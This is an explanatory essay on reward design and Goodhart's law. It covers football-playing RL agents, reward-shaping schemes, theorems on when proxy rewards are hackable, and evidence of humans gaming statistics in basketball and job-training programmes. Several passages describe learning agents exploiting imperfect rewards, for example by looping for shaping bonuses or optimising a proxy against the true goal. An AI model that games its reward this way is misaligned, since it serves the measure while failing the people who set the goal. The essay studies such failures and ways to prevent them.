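Andre and Teller did not use potentials for their 1998 RoboCup team. They limited how much each lesser achievement could contribute. Their scoring rule gives penalty points, so a lower total is better:

| Achievement, least important first | How Andre and Teller scored it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | Distance reached, as a fraction of the starting distance | Up to 0.001 |
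| Kicking | Improves with kicks that roll far enough, worsens with missed chances | Up to 0.01 |
| Territory | How much, and how deep, the ball is in the team's own half | Up to 0.1 |
| Moving at all | Penalty unless the player turns once and runs forward once | Up to 1 |
| Scoring | One point off for each goal, ten at most | 1 to 10 |
| Result | 10 for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss | 10 to 40 |

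Tapping the ball all match gains a player very little under this rule. The kicking item starts at 0.005 and falls to zero for perfect kicking, so the most a player can gain from it is 1/200 of what one goal counts for. A kick also has to send the ball just out of kicking range to count, which excludes the smallest taps. Walking back and forth near the ball is no better, because the nearness item contributes at most 0.001. Andre and Teller stressed that once a team learns to score, the lesser items have no appreciable effect.

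Before that point, the lesser items alone determine a team's standing, so a team that cannot score can still improve its standing by kicking aimlessly. Andre and Teller limited the damage with a series of tests. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds. It then faced opponents that stood still and kicked the ball away, and then the 1997 champions. A team that failed a test received the worst possible score for every match it did not reach, so it could not get past the empty field by kicking the ball without scoring.

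The rule also counts goals scored but not goals conceded, except through the result, so a team that loses 6–5 ranks above one that loses 1–0. In an extreme case, a defeat with ten goals scored comes to 40 − 10 = 30, the same as a goalless draw, although the result was supposed to outweigh everything else. And the intended order of priorities applies to what happened in a match, not to probabilities. Keeping the ball upfield can gain up to 0.1 every time, more than a one-in-twenty chance of a consolation goal is worth.

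### Paying for each checkpoint once

Google Research Football blocks repetition in another way. Its basic reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. To help beginners, Kurach and colleagues offered a second version with ten checkpoint regions, defined by distance from the opponent's goal. A team receives 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each region during an episode, so passing back and forth across a boundary earns nothing after the first crossing.

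A plain version of this rule would discourage long shots, because a player who scored from far out would miss the remaining checkpoints. Kurach and colleagues avoided this by giving the team any uncollected checkpoint reward when it scores. Apart from discounting, every team that scores at least once therefore gets the full checkpoint reward of 1.0, whichever route it took, so the checkpoints cannot change how two policies rank if both are certain to score.

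Rewards for intermediate steps can change which strategy ranks higher when a team might not score at all. Carrying the ball through all ten regions earns as much as a goal, even if no shot follows. A team that does this and loses 1–0 gets a total reward of 0, the same as a team that stays back and draws 0–0. But the distortion is limited to 1.0, and once a team has collected the rewards for all ten regions, only goals can raise its total.

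Kurach and colleagues measured how checkpoints affected the intended result, goal difference over full matches. They trained three learning methods with each reward, five times per setting. Against the hardest built-in opponent, only programs trained with checkpoints for 500 million steps achieved a positive goal difference. Checkpoints clearly sped up two of the methods but made little difference to the third.

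Even this simple tally misses some events. *What are possible rewards when checkpoints are enabled?* (Januszewski, 2020), a forum thread, describes an exercise in which the player starts close to an empty goal, already past most of the checkpoints. Moving forward on the first step earned 0.9, but many other first actions earned nothing. Anton Raichuk, one of the simulator's developers, traced this to passes that happened between two of the simulator's time steps, which are 100 milliseconds apart, so the simulator never registered the player as having the ball. The developers leaned towards leaving the fault alone because fixing it would have meant rerunning all their experiments. The fault withholds a reward but never repeats one, so an agent can't gain by looping, though it does make passing look worse than it is in that exercise.

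### Shaped rewards in recent football research

Wakabayashi, Yamazaki and Ohara described football programs that crowd around the ball or shoot too early in *Construction of Football Agents by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They suspected the cause was reward functions that give a fixed amount for an event regardless of the situation. Their own basic reward function does this for eight events, including receiving a pass, which is what the fictional club paid its footballer for.

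Wakabayashi and colleagues kept the eight events but adjusted the rewards. A shot receives a larger reward from places where real players often shoot. A second term rewards a player for positions, relative to teammates, opponents and the goal, that resemble those in data from real matches. In exercises with four attackers against eight defenders, they found that this positional reward brought the programs' behaviour closer to that of human players. Their goal was resemblance, so the result does not show that the programs scored more. It also doesn't prove that fixed rewards caused the crowding, since they had suggested this only as one possible cause.

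Designers often reward a robot for every moment it stays upright, and it can collect that reward by standing still. In the reward table of *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025), the robot gains reward for surviving each time step but loses 100 when it stays nearly motionless for a second. The deduction blocks standing still, though the robot might get around it by fidgeting. The table also includes rewards for reducing the distance from robot to ball and from ball to goal. Like the circling bicycle, the robot could collect these rewards by repeatedly increasing and then reducing the distances, unless increases are penalized as much as reductions are rewarded.

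Syarubany, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer*, dealt with the same loop by cutting the survival reward to a tenth until the robot touches the ball. Their ordinary rewards gave little guidance to a robot that was starting to fall, so they added a potential-based bonus for balance. The potential measured how securely the robot was balanced and how far it was from falling. The theorem let them give this bonus a large weight without reducing the quality of the kick. They met both of the theorem's conditions by using the learner's own discount factor and setting the potential to zero only when an episode truly ended. They did not train a robot without the bonus for comparison, so its contribution is unknown.

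In their results, a count of touches would greatly overstate success. The final program had seven kicks in different directions and was tested in simulation on sending the ball to a target five metres away. On average, it touched the ball in 96.7 percent of attempts, but the ball passed within half a metre of the target in only 15.4 percent. Two of the kicks touched the ball every time, yet sent it that close in only 10.2 and 7.6 percent of attempts. A backward kick touched the ball in 92 percent of attempts and sent it that close in 0.8 percent.

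This was poor aim, not specification gaming. Accuracy had the largest weight among the shooting rewards, and seven separately trained programs had averaged 33.2 percent before Syarubany and colleagues merged them into one. Correcting the direction of the three kicks raised their success rates to between 20 and 29 percent.

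## When optimising a stand-in defeats the goal

The shaping theorem concerns bonuses added to a reward that is already right. The footballer's club has no such reward, because it pays for passes but wants goals. Statisticians, economists and reinforcement learning theorists have worked out what can happen in this situation. Their results differ on how bad the outcome can be, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the player can do and how hard he tries to raise his score. We can test these results on the footballer's small table of options. Dropping back gives him 40 passes and his team 0.8 expected goals, while running behind the defence gives 12 passes and 1.5 expected goals.

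### Picking the top scorer

A stand-in can disappoint even if nobody tries to exploit it. Suppose a club holds trials and signs the player with the highest score. Each score is the player's true value, in expected team goals per match, plus luck unrelated to that value. The player it signs is probably good, but he is probably also lucky, so on average his value is lower than his score.

If value and luck both follow normal distributions and luck averages zero, the expected value of a player who scores s is

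E[value | score = s] = m + k(s − m), where k = σ<sub>V</sub><sup>2</sup> / (σ<sub>V</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>L</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Here m is the average value of all the candidates, and σ<sub>V</sub> and σ<sub>L</sub> are the standard deviations of value and luck. If m is 1.0 and both standard deviations are 0.2, then k is one half. The best of 100 players will score about 1.71 on average, but his expected value is only about 1.35. With 10,000 players, the top score rises to about 2.09 and the expected value to 1.54. The gap between score and expected value grows, but the expected value still rises. The club should therefore still sign the top scorer, but expect less of him than his score suggests.

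This reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, or how often very large errors occur. Suppose a typing error turns one score in 1,000 into 99. Among 100 players there is a 90 percent chance of no such error, and the top scorer's expected value is still about 1.32. Among 10,000 players there will be about ten such errors, and the club will almost certainly sign one of the affected players, whose expected value is 1.0, the same as that of a player chosen at random.

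El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and adds a benign case.

The footballer gets more passes and fewer goals because of what he chooses to do, not because of luck. Luck averages out over many matches, and his figures are already long-run averages, so another season would not change them.

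### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Scott Garrabrant sorted failures like these into four kinds in 2017, in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and developed the scheme with David Manheim in a 2018 paper. The examples come from basketball:

| Kind | Why the measure fails | Basketball example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure reflects the goal plus something else, and selection picks up both | A team drafts on height alone and passes over better, shorter players |
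| Extremal | At extreme values, measure and goal no longer go together as they usually do | Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Measure and goal go together, but raising the measure does not raise the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | People who know the measure act to score well on it | Hopeful players lie about their height |

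*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as apparently the easiest to overcome, since a statistician can discount the score as in the formula above. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), Manheim and Garrabrant also divide the causal kind by how the measure and the goal are related, and the adversarial kind by how the regulator and the agent behave.

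The footballer fits three of the rows. Last season, finding space produced both passes and goals, so paying for passes alone is a causal failure. If nobody received 40 passes in last season's records, it is also an extremal failure. It is adversarial too, because he changed his game when the club announced the payments. The classification is useful for thinking of things to check, but it doesn't predict how much a club will lose.

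### Paying for one task out of two

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They showed that paying for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others.

A simplified version fits the footballer. Let x be the share of each match he spends dropping back, with the rest spent running behind. He then receives 12 + 28x passes, and his team scores 1.5 − 0.7x goals. Left to himself he would choose x = 0.2. Moving away from that mix bores or tires him, at a cost that we can set at 35(x − 0.2)<sup>2</sup> in the same units as his pay. If the club pays p credits per pass, he maximises

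p(12 + 28x) − 35(x − 0.2)<sup>2</sup>

Setting the derivative to zero gives 28p = 70(x − 0.2), or x = 0.2 + 0.4p. Without a bonus, he receives 17.6 passes and the team scores 1.36 goals. A bonus of one credit raises his passes to 28.8 and lowers the goals to 1.08. At two credits he drops back all the time, which again gives 40 passes and 0.8 goals. The bonus increases his passes, but each credit lowers the team's goals by 0.28, so the club should not offer a bonus.

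Holmström and Milgrom likewise found that a fixed wage can be better than pay tied to the measurable part of a job. They discussed teachers, who might neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking if paid according to test scores. The argument assumes that people do a reasonable job without a bonus, as the footballer does when he chooses x = 0.2 for himself.

The fixed length of a match matters a good deal, because each minute of dropping back takes a minute from running. Suppose the player could also stand still, which earns no passes and leaves the team with 0.2 goals over a whole match. Now let each extra minute of dropping back take c minutes from running and the rest from standing still. Over a whole match, dropping back is worth 0.6 goals more than standing still, and running is worth 1.3 more. A bonus for passes therefore raises goals only if 0.6 is greater than 1.3c, so c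 must be below about 0.46. The bonus may be worthwhile for a lazy player, who would mostly give up standing still, but not for an industrious one, who would mostly give up running.

Employers can also redesign the job. Holmström and Milgrom suggested giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A club could pay a midfielder for passes and give its striker a flat wage.

A year later George Baker asked which measures are worth paying for. He showed that this depends on whether the agent's own effort moves the measure and the output together, not on how strongly the two correlate.

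Suppose the figures in the table average over equal numbers of weak and strong opponents. Against a weak opponent, the player receives 10 more passes than average and his team scores 0.5 more goals. Against a strong one, he receives 10 fewer passes and the team scores 0.5 fewer goals. A player who ran behind the defence all last season therefore averaged 22 passes and 2.0 team goals against weak opponents, and 2 passes and 1.0 team goals against strong ones. If those averages held in every match, his passes and the team's goals would be perfectly correlated, but only because both depended on the opponent. If he drops back, he receives 28 more passes and the team scores 0.7 fewer goals, whoever the opponent is.

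In a simple version of Baker's model, in which the agent's costs rise with the square of his effort, the best payment per unit of the measure is

b = E[effect on output × effect on measure] / E[(effect on measure)<sup>2</sup>]

Both effects are measured for one more unit of effort. For the footballer's choice to drop back, the best payment is (−0.7 × 28) / 28<sup>2</sup>, or −1/40, so the club should fine him the value of a fortieth of a goal for every pass he receives. This agrees with the earlier finding that a goal must count for more than 40 passes before he will make the runs. But the formula gives the best payment only for the choices in the model. In practice the fine would be a terrible rule, because he could avoid it by standing still.

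### When two rewards can disagree

Economists usually ask how best to pay for a particular job. Reinforcement learning theorists have asked whether any imperfect reward can be safe whatever the agent does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies comes out in opposite orders under them. Write J<sub>1</sub>(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under the first function and J<sub>2</sub>(π) for its total under the second. The functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

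J<sub>1</sub>(π) < J<sub>1</sub>(π′) and J<sub>2</sub>(π) > J<sub>2</sub>(π′)

Passes and goals are hackable, as the footballer's table shows. A tie under either function does not count as a disagreement.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, its reward and the owner's form an unhackable pair, because the robot cannot raise its reward in a way that leaves the owner worse off. It may still never clean the kitchen. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value twice as much.

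Rewarding a cleaning robot equally for rooms of unequal value can also go wrong. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, equal rewards are unhackable because cleaning more rooms is always worth more. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen.

The robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Most agents have far more, and many can act at random, for example by turning left with a probability of 0.3. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can choose among all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is the same for every policy or the two rank all policies identically, as they do when one is the other plus a potential-based shaping bonus. The result still holds when the agent is limited to policies that come close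 to the maximum reward, or to policies that act almost without randomness.

The footballer example shows why randomness matters. He can follow one of three policies: standing still (0.2 goals), dropping back (0.8) or running behind (1.5). The club pays him one credit for a match in which he runs behind and nothing otherwise. This reward is crude, but it is unhackable because none of the three policies earns more credits than another while producing fewer goals.

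Now suppose he chooses at random before each match whether to run or stand still. If he runs in 10 percent of matches, he averages 0.1 credits and the team averages 0.33 goals. If he always drops back, he gets no credits and the team averages 0.8 goals. Choosing at random earns him more credits, but the team scores fewer goals, so the reward has become hackable. The same happens if he runs in any share of matches between 0 and about 46 percent.

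An unhackable reward can differ from the true reward only where one of them has a tie and the other does not. Here, dropping back and standing still earn the same credits, and mixing in a few runs breaks the tie in the wrong direction. Skalse and colleagues needed a more technical proof for agents that randomise every action, because that differs from choosing at random once and sticking to the result.

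If the agent has a finite list of policies, the list may not include the random mixture of policies that makes a proxy hackable. For finite lists, Skalse and colleagues proved a more favourable result: for any true reward, there is an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Before any two policies swap places in the ranking, some pair must tie, and at that moment the reward has not reversed the order of any pair.

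*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in that result. Each policy has a set of visit counts, which record how often it leads to each situation and action, with later visits counting for less. The favourable result fails if the visit counts of all the listed policies lie on a single line. The footballer's original table has only two policies, and two points always lie on a line, so the result does not cover it. Any reward that distinguishes two policies ranks them either correctly or in reverse, so a reward can be imperfect and still unhackable only if there are at least three policies.

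The same paper gives a more intuitive proof of the unfavourable result. It pictures policies as places on a map, where each place has two heights, one for each reward. Where the two uphill directions differ even slightly, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. If the directions are the same everywhere, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

### Comparing a proxy with past behaviour

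Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too strict a test because nearly every imperfect reward fails it, which makes it little help in choosing between them. They start from how designers usually choose a proxy, by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking something that correlates with success there. They call this ordinary behaviour the base policy.

Under one definition, a proxy is a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one example, a few automated cars drive among human drivers and are rewarded for average speed. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but the automated cars can raise it by blocking the slip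 roads. This keeps the motorway clear while other drivers wait indefinitely to join it.

In the footballer example, last season is the base policy and each match is one step. Suppose he dropped back in one match in ten, chosen at random, and ran behind in the others, against the same mix of weak and strong opponents. The correlation between passes and goals is then about 0.46, so passes qualify as a proxy, and the team averages 1.43 goals a match. Once the club pays him for passes, he always drops back and the average falls to 0.8, which counts as hacking. If he had mostly stood still last season, the same switch would have counted as an improvement, even though the team would still score 0.7 fewer goals a match than it could.

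The verdict therefore depends on what the result is compared with. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* argues that falling short of the best possible result need not be harmful. It measures harm against what would happen with no agent at all, which for the footballer means leaving him out of the team. It measures catastrophe against a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. That value is typically far lower, because past human effort has shaped so much of the world to suit people. A robot that knocks over a vase is harmful by the first measure but not catastrophic by the second.

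Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how much harm a new policy can do:

(true gain) / σ<sub>R</sub> ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain) / σ<sub>P</sub> − √((1 − r<sup>2</sup>)χ<sup>2</sup>)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy. Under that policy, σ<sub>R</sub> and σ<sub>P</sub> are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. χ<sup>2</sup> measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is zero if nothing changes and becomes large if the agent spends its time on things it used to do rarely.

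When the footballer switches to dropping back in every match, he gains 25.2 passes, or 1.93 standard deviations. Here χ<sup>2</sup> is 9, so the last term is 2.67. The formula then guarantees only that the team will lose no more than 0.88 goals a match, and the actual loss is 0.63.

The club could instead penalise him for changing his play, by the amount the formula implies. In this example the penalty outweighs the extra passes, so he does best by playing as he did last season, which avoids hacking but gains the club nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee an improvement, but such penalties often allowed one in their experiments.

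The penalty has to account for the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions, because small changes in action can add up. If a program gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each dose than the base policy would, its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose may end up far outside the healthy range.

The theorem also covers only behaviour that occurred under the base policy, so it doesn't apply to a new trick. If the footballer had run behind in every match last season, the correlation would have been perfect, but the club couldn't use the theorem to predict what would happen when he first dropped back.

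### Why the goal can rise before it falls

Optimising a proxy often helps at first and then does damage. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. These points form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

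If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, a learner that follows the proxy also improves the true reward at first. Eventually it reaches a face of the solid. It can then raise the proxy only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

With three policies, the solid for the footballer is a triangle. A beginner who divides his time equally between standing still, dropping back and running behind gets 17.3 passes, and his team scores 0.83 goals. The quickest way for him to get more passes is to drop back more, mostly by standing still less. When he no longer stands still at all, he drops back 77 percent of the time and runs behind for the other 23 percent, which gives him 33.5 passes and his team 0.96 goals. From there he can get more passes only by giving up his runs. He ends with 40 passes, and his team scores 0.8 goals,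 fewer than when he started. If a player never stands still to begin with, getting more passes lowers his team's goals from the start.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its rate when movement is unconstrained. At that point, the direction of travel is so far from the proxy's direction that it could be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction.

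In the footballer's triangle the angle is about 76 degrees, so the threshold, sin θ, is 0.97. Along the edge he gains passes at only 68 percent of the free rate, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops him there. A manager who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 40 degrees would use a threshold of 0.64 and let him continue. Even with the correct angle, the rule stops the team at 0.96 goals when it could have scored 1.5. In Karwowski and colleagues' tests, stopping early always prevented the decline, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average.

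### How far these are worst cases

Many of these results concern what could happen, and a real program may never find the pair of policies that makes a reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues largely accept this, calling their definition arguably too strict and saying that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. A dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable if the robot could in theory neglect the dishes and solve climate change instead, but the robot is very unlikely to discover how. They worry more about simple behaviour that serves the true goal and scores modestly on the proxy. A program may learn this behaviour early, and its designers may come to trust the reward just before further training makes the program's behaviour worse.

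Karwowski and colleagues simulated the optimisation of proxies in small, artificial environments, where each proxy was a blend of the true reward and another random reward. Nearly all such proxies are hackable in principle, but the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 percent of the experiments. The figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often designers' own proxies fail.

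The strict definition counts even tiny disagreements. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes it by counting a disagreement only when the difference between the two policies exceeds some tolerance ε in both directions. The paper applies this to errors in a simulator, which can mislead a program even when its reward is correct. For example, a footballer who trains against simulated defenders that never follow him could learn runs that fail against real defenders.

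The paper derives a safe planning horizon from the tolerance and the simulator's error. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the simulator's probabilities are off by at most 1 percent, and the designer tolerates a disagreement of 1. The program is then safe if its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for discount factor γ, is at most 11 steps. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and the same error can produce a disagreement of nearly 50, about half the largest possible total.

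A reward that fails badly may need only a small repair. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that correcting the rewards for a few transitions between states can be enough to restore the best behaviour. In their method, people compare the program's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the method then mainly lowers rewards that were too high. The footballer's club might only have to stop awarding credits for passes received in his own half. Some policy could still hack the new scheme, but the player would lose his easiest way of earning credits without helping the team.

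The theorems are also less reassuring when their assumptions fail. The selection formula assumes that candidates cannot influence their luck. If they learn how the trial works and practise for it, the club has an incentive problem that it can't solve just by discounting the scores. The stopping rule assumes that a learner improves gradually, but a program that suddenly finds a much better way to score may pass the safe stopping point in a single step.

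The favourable result for finite lists guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but a designer still has to find it. With three policies, the club can compare every pair. An agent with three actions in each of ten situations has 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, policies even if it never acts at random, which makes more than 1.7 billion pairs. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. For the club, that would mean playing some matches and counting the goals.

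## People judged by a statistic: evidence from sport and work

The models assume that the footballer plays for whatever the club credits. Real people may also care about winning, take pride in their work or worry about what colleagues think of them. Records of actual performance are needed to find out whether they behave as he does, and how much their employers lose if they do. Detailed records exist for professional basketball and for an American job-training programme that economists have studied closely.

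### Long shots at the end of a quarter

When a basketball player has the ball far from the basket with a second left in the quarter, his team has almost nothing to lose if he shoots, because the opponents will have no time to score after a miss. Players often avoid the shot anyway. According to NBC Sports' *NBA will no longer count end-of-quarter heaves as a shot attempt*, the player usually takes a dribble and hesitates just long enough for the buzzer to sound before he releases the ball, so the shot doesn't count whether or not it goes in. NBC Sports reports that this happens at least once in almost every game, and that players do it to protect their shooting percentage, the share of their shots that go in.

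Unlike the footballer, who raises his tally by doing more, a basketball player can protect his shooting percentage by declining difficult shots. Any shot with a lower chance of success than his current percentage will, on average, lower it. Fox Sports' *NBA 'Heave Rule' Allows Deep End-of-Quarter Shots Without Hurting Percentages* cites a success rate of about 4 percent for long shots at the end of a quarter in the 2024–25 season. If a player who has made 120 of his 300 three-point shots, or 40 percent, takes 20 of these long shots, then on average his percentage will fall to about 37.8 and his team will gain 2.4 points.

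The team therefore loses very little when he refuses. A team that passed up one such shot in each of its 82 games would give up about 10 points over the season. The 4 percent also covers only the shots players chose to take, and the ones they avoided may have been harder.

In September 2025 the NBA changed how it records missed long shots at the end of quarters, CBS Sports reported in *NBA to count missed end-of-quarter heaves as team field goals* (2025). The new rule covers shots from at least 36 feet in the last three seconds of the first three quarters, on plays that start in the team's own half. A miss now counts as a team attempt and doesn't affect the player's shooting percentage. If he scores, he presumably still gets the credit, in which case a long shot can only help his figures.

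So far, the evidence on whether players responded to the change is anecdotal. In *3 NBA Rules That Need to Change*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, Bergstrom (2026) wrote that players had been shooting freely from half-court and beyond, and credited the rule with a three-quarter-court shot that Miles Bridges made on 17 January. Bergstrom gave no counts, and people remember a spectacular shot more easily than the misses around it. A proper comparison would measure how many long shots players took per chance to take one, in each season before and after the change. It would also include shots released just after the buzzer, which should become rarer if players had been delaying on purpose.

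That delay is the best evidence of motive. A player who thought the shot was useless could hold the ball. Shooting too late makes sense only if he wants to look willing without adding a miss to his record. Money may be part of the reason, since CBS Sports notes that some contracts include bonuses tied to shooting percentage. But the explanation comes from journalists watching from outside, and nobody can tell a player's motive from a single late shot.

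Some players took the shots anyway. Denver Sports calculated that Nikola Jokic of the Denver Nuggets would have been the league's third-best three-point shooter in 2024–25 if the rule had already applied. He accepted a worse statistic for a small benefit to his team, though this was less of a risk for a star like him than for most players.

### Baskets, assists and pay

Passing matters far more to a basketball team than the late shots, a minor habit that does little harm. In a 1975 essay that became the classic statement of the problem in management, Kerr argued, without giving figures, that passing can hurt a college player's chances of a professional career. Uhlmann and Barnes (2014) looked for the same pattern among professionals in *Selfish Play Increases during High-Stakes NBA Games*.

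The study used the contracts of 131 NBA players who signed after the 2003–04 and 2004–05 seasons. It excluded rookies, whose pay does not depend on earlier NBA performance. It related each player's new salary to his baskets and his assists, which are passes that lead directly to a teammate's basket. It adjusted for his previous salary, minutes played, turnovers and whether he played centre, a higher-paid position.

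Each extra basket was associated with about $22,000 more in salary, and each extra assist with about $6,100 less. For a player with 50 more baskets than an otherwise similar colleague, the difference comes to $1.1 million, in a sample where the average salary was $5.2 million. The estimate for assists is less certain and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Uhlmann and Barnes attribute the negative association with assists to the baskets a player gives up when he passes, which would mean that teams pay for scoring rather than penalize passing itself.

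The figures compare different players, so they can't show what would happen if one player changed his game. Players who pass often may do so because they score poorly, and teams may have good reason to pay more for the ability to score because it is scarce.

Uhlmann and Barnes also asked whether players pass less when more people are watching. Using nine seasons of records for all 30 teams, they compared each playoff team's assists per basket in the playoffs with its regular-season figure. The ratio fell from 0.59 to 0.54, which is about two fewer assisted baskets per game for a team that makes 40. The drop was larger than the usual variation between teams, so it was probably not due to chance.

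Stronger defending in the playoffs is a better alternative explanation. Uhlmann and Barnes divided assists by baskets so that low scoring alone would not look like selfish play. But a good defence may break up passing moves in particular and leave players to score on their own. Coaches may also give their best scorers more time on the court in the playoffs. Either would lower the ratio even if every player cared only about winning.

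In the playoffs, teams with more assists per basket won more games. An additional 0.05 assists per basket was associated with about 0.8 more wins on average, although the uncertainty range runs from almost zero to about 1.5. In the regular season, the link was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Even if passing does cause wins, a league-wide decline in passing can't reduce the total number of wins, because every game has a winner. The teams hurt would be those that pass less than their opponents.

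This is weaker evidence of gaming than the late shots. Uhlmann and Barnes acknowledge that they don't know whether players were after money or acclaim. They didn't compare players in the last year of a contract with players who had just signed one, which would have been a sharper test. A player might also sincerely believe that he helps his team most by shooting, especially if coaches and crowds have praised him for it all his life.

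The player may even be right about what his employer wants. Uhlmann and Barnes point out that teams also exist to fill stadiums and sell merchandise, and owners may pay scorers because fans come to see them. Kerr's warning about what rewarders really want applies here, because an owner who wants ticket sales is sensible to pay for baskets, and a player who scores them is doing what he is paid to do.

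### Choosing the day to report

The job-training programme had a clearer goal. Congress created it in 1982 to help poor Americans find work and earn more, and more than 620 local centres ran it with considerable freedom. It succeeded if trainees earned more over the rest of their lives than they would have without training, but nobody can observe what any one trainee would have earned otherwise. Courty and Marschke (2003) report in *Making Government Accountable* that a randomised experiment at just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. At the same cost per centre, an experiment covering every centre would have cost about $800 million.

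The US Department of Labor therefore judged centres largely by a stand-in, the employment rate, which was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their files. A centre that met its target received a small budget increase. Under an earlier programme, some centres had kept people's files open for two or three years after the last contact, apparently to avoid recording them as failures. The Department now required centres to close the file of anyone who had received no training for 90 days.

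Training centres could still choose the day on which they closed each person's file. Suppose 100 people finish training and 52 have jobs. The centre closes those 52 files immediately, before anyone can lose a job. Another 13 people find work over the next 90 days, and the centre closes each file as soon as the job begins. It closes the remaining 35 on the last permitted day. It reports an employment rate of 65 percent, although there may never have been a day on which 65 of the 100 were working.

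Those numbers are invented, but the centres did behave this way on average. Courty and Marschke estimate that reported employment rates would have been 20 percent lower, which is the difference between 65 and 52, if the rules had made centres report on the day training ended.

Staff may keep a file open because they are still helping the trainee look for work. The end of the financial year provides a way to check this. Each centre's figures restarted from zero in the new year, so it had to decide whether to count its waiting, unemployed trainees in this year's figures or the next. The table shows this choice for three imaginary centres with a target of 64 percent. Each has closed 200 files so far and has 10 unemployed trainees waiting.

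| Employed, out of 200 | Rate so far | Rate after closing the 10 files | Better move for the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 65.0% | 61.9% | Wait until next year |
| 150 | 75.0% | 71.4% | Close them now |
| 100 | 50.0% | 47.6% | Close them now |

The second centre can have ten failures this year and still meet its target, and the third has already missed its own, so only the first has a reason to delay closing an unemployed trainee's file. Courty and Marschke found in the records that centres did close these files sooner when they were far above or far below the target. A trainee's need for more help has nothing to do with how close her centre is to its target, so this is good evidence that managers were timing the closures to improve the figure. They did so even though the reward went to the centre's budget and not to them personally.

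In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) concluded that moving dates in files, which could have been harmless, hurt the programme's true goal. The centres that timed their reports most aggressively produced the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. Courty and Marschke attribute this to staff having less time for training when they watch the files for the best day to report. Their 2003 account of the finding gives its direction but not its size.

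This is unusual and valuable, because studies of real workplaces can seldom compare a measure with the goal it stands for. But the comparison is between centres, and a badly run centre might both train people poorly and depend more on timing to reach its target. In that case, stopping the timing would not raise anyone's earnings.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose a way to detect gaming without observing it directly. They compare how closely a measure follows the true goal before and after the organisation starts rewarding the measure. If people are gaming the measure, the correlation should fall after the reward is introduced, as Goodhart's law suggests. They found evidence of such a fall in data from a public organisation. Changes in the labour market or the mix of clients could also weaken the correlation, so the test works best when little else changes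 at the same time.

### A new measure and new responses

In 1990 the Department began to judge centres by how much trainees worked and earned in the three months after leaving the programme. A longer period makes the exact starting day less important. The Department also dropped a measure of cost per trainee employed. Budgets were fixed, so a centre could lower that cost only by getting more people into jobs, and officials had come to think that this encouraged quick placements over longer training.

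Courty and Marschke later surveyed centre staff by telephone about the new measure. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part said case managers had begun to follow trainees through the three months. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances in that period, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees on until it ended. All the administrators said they stopped contacting trainees after the third month.

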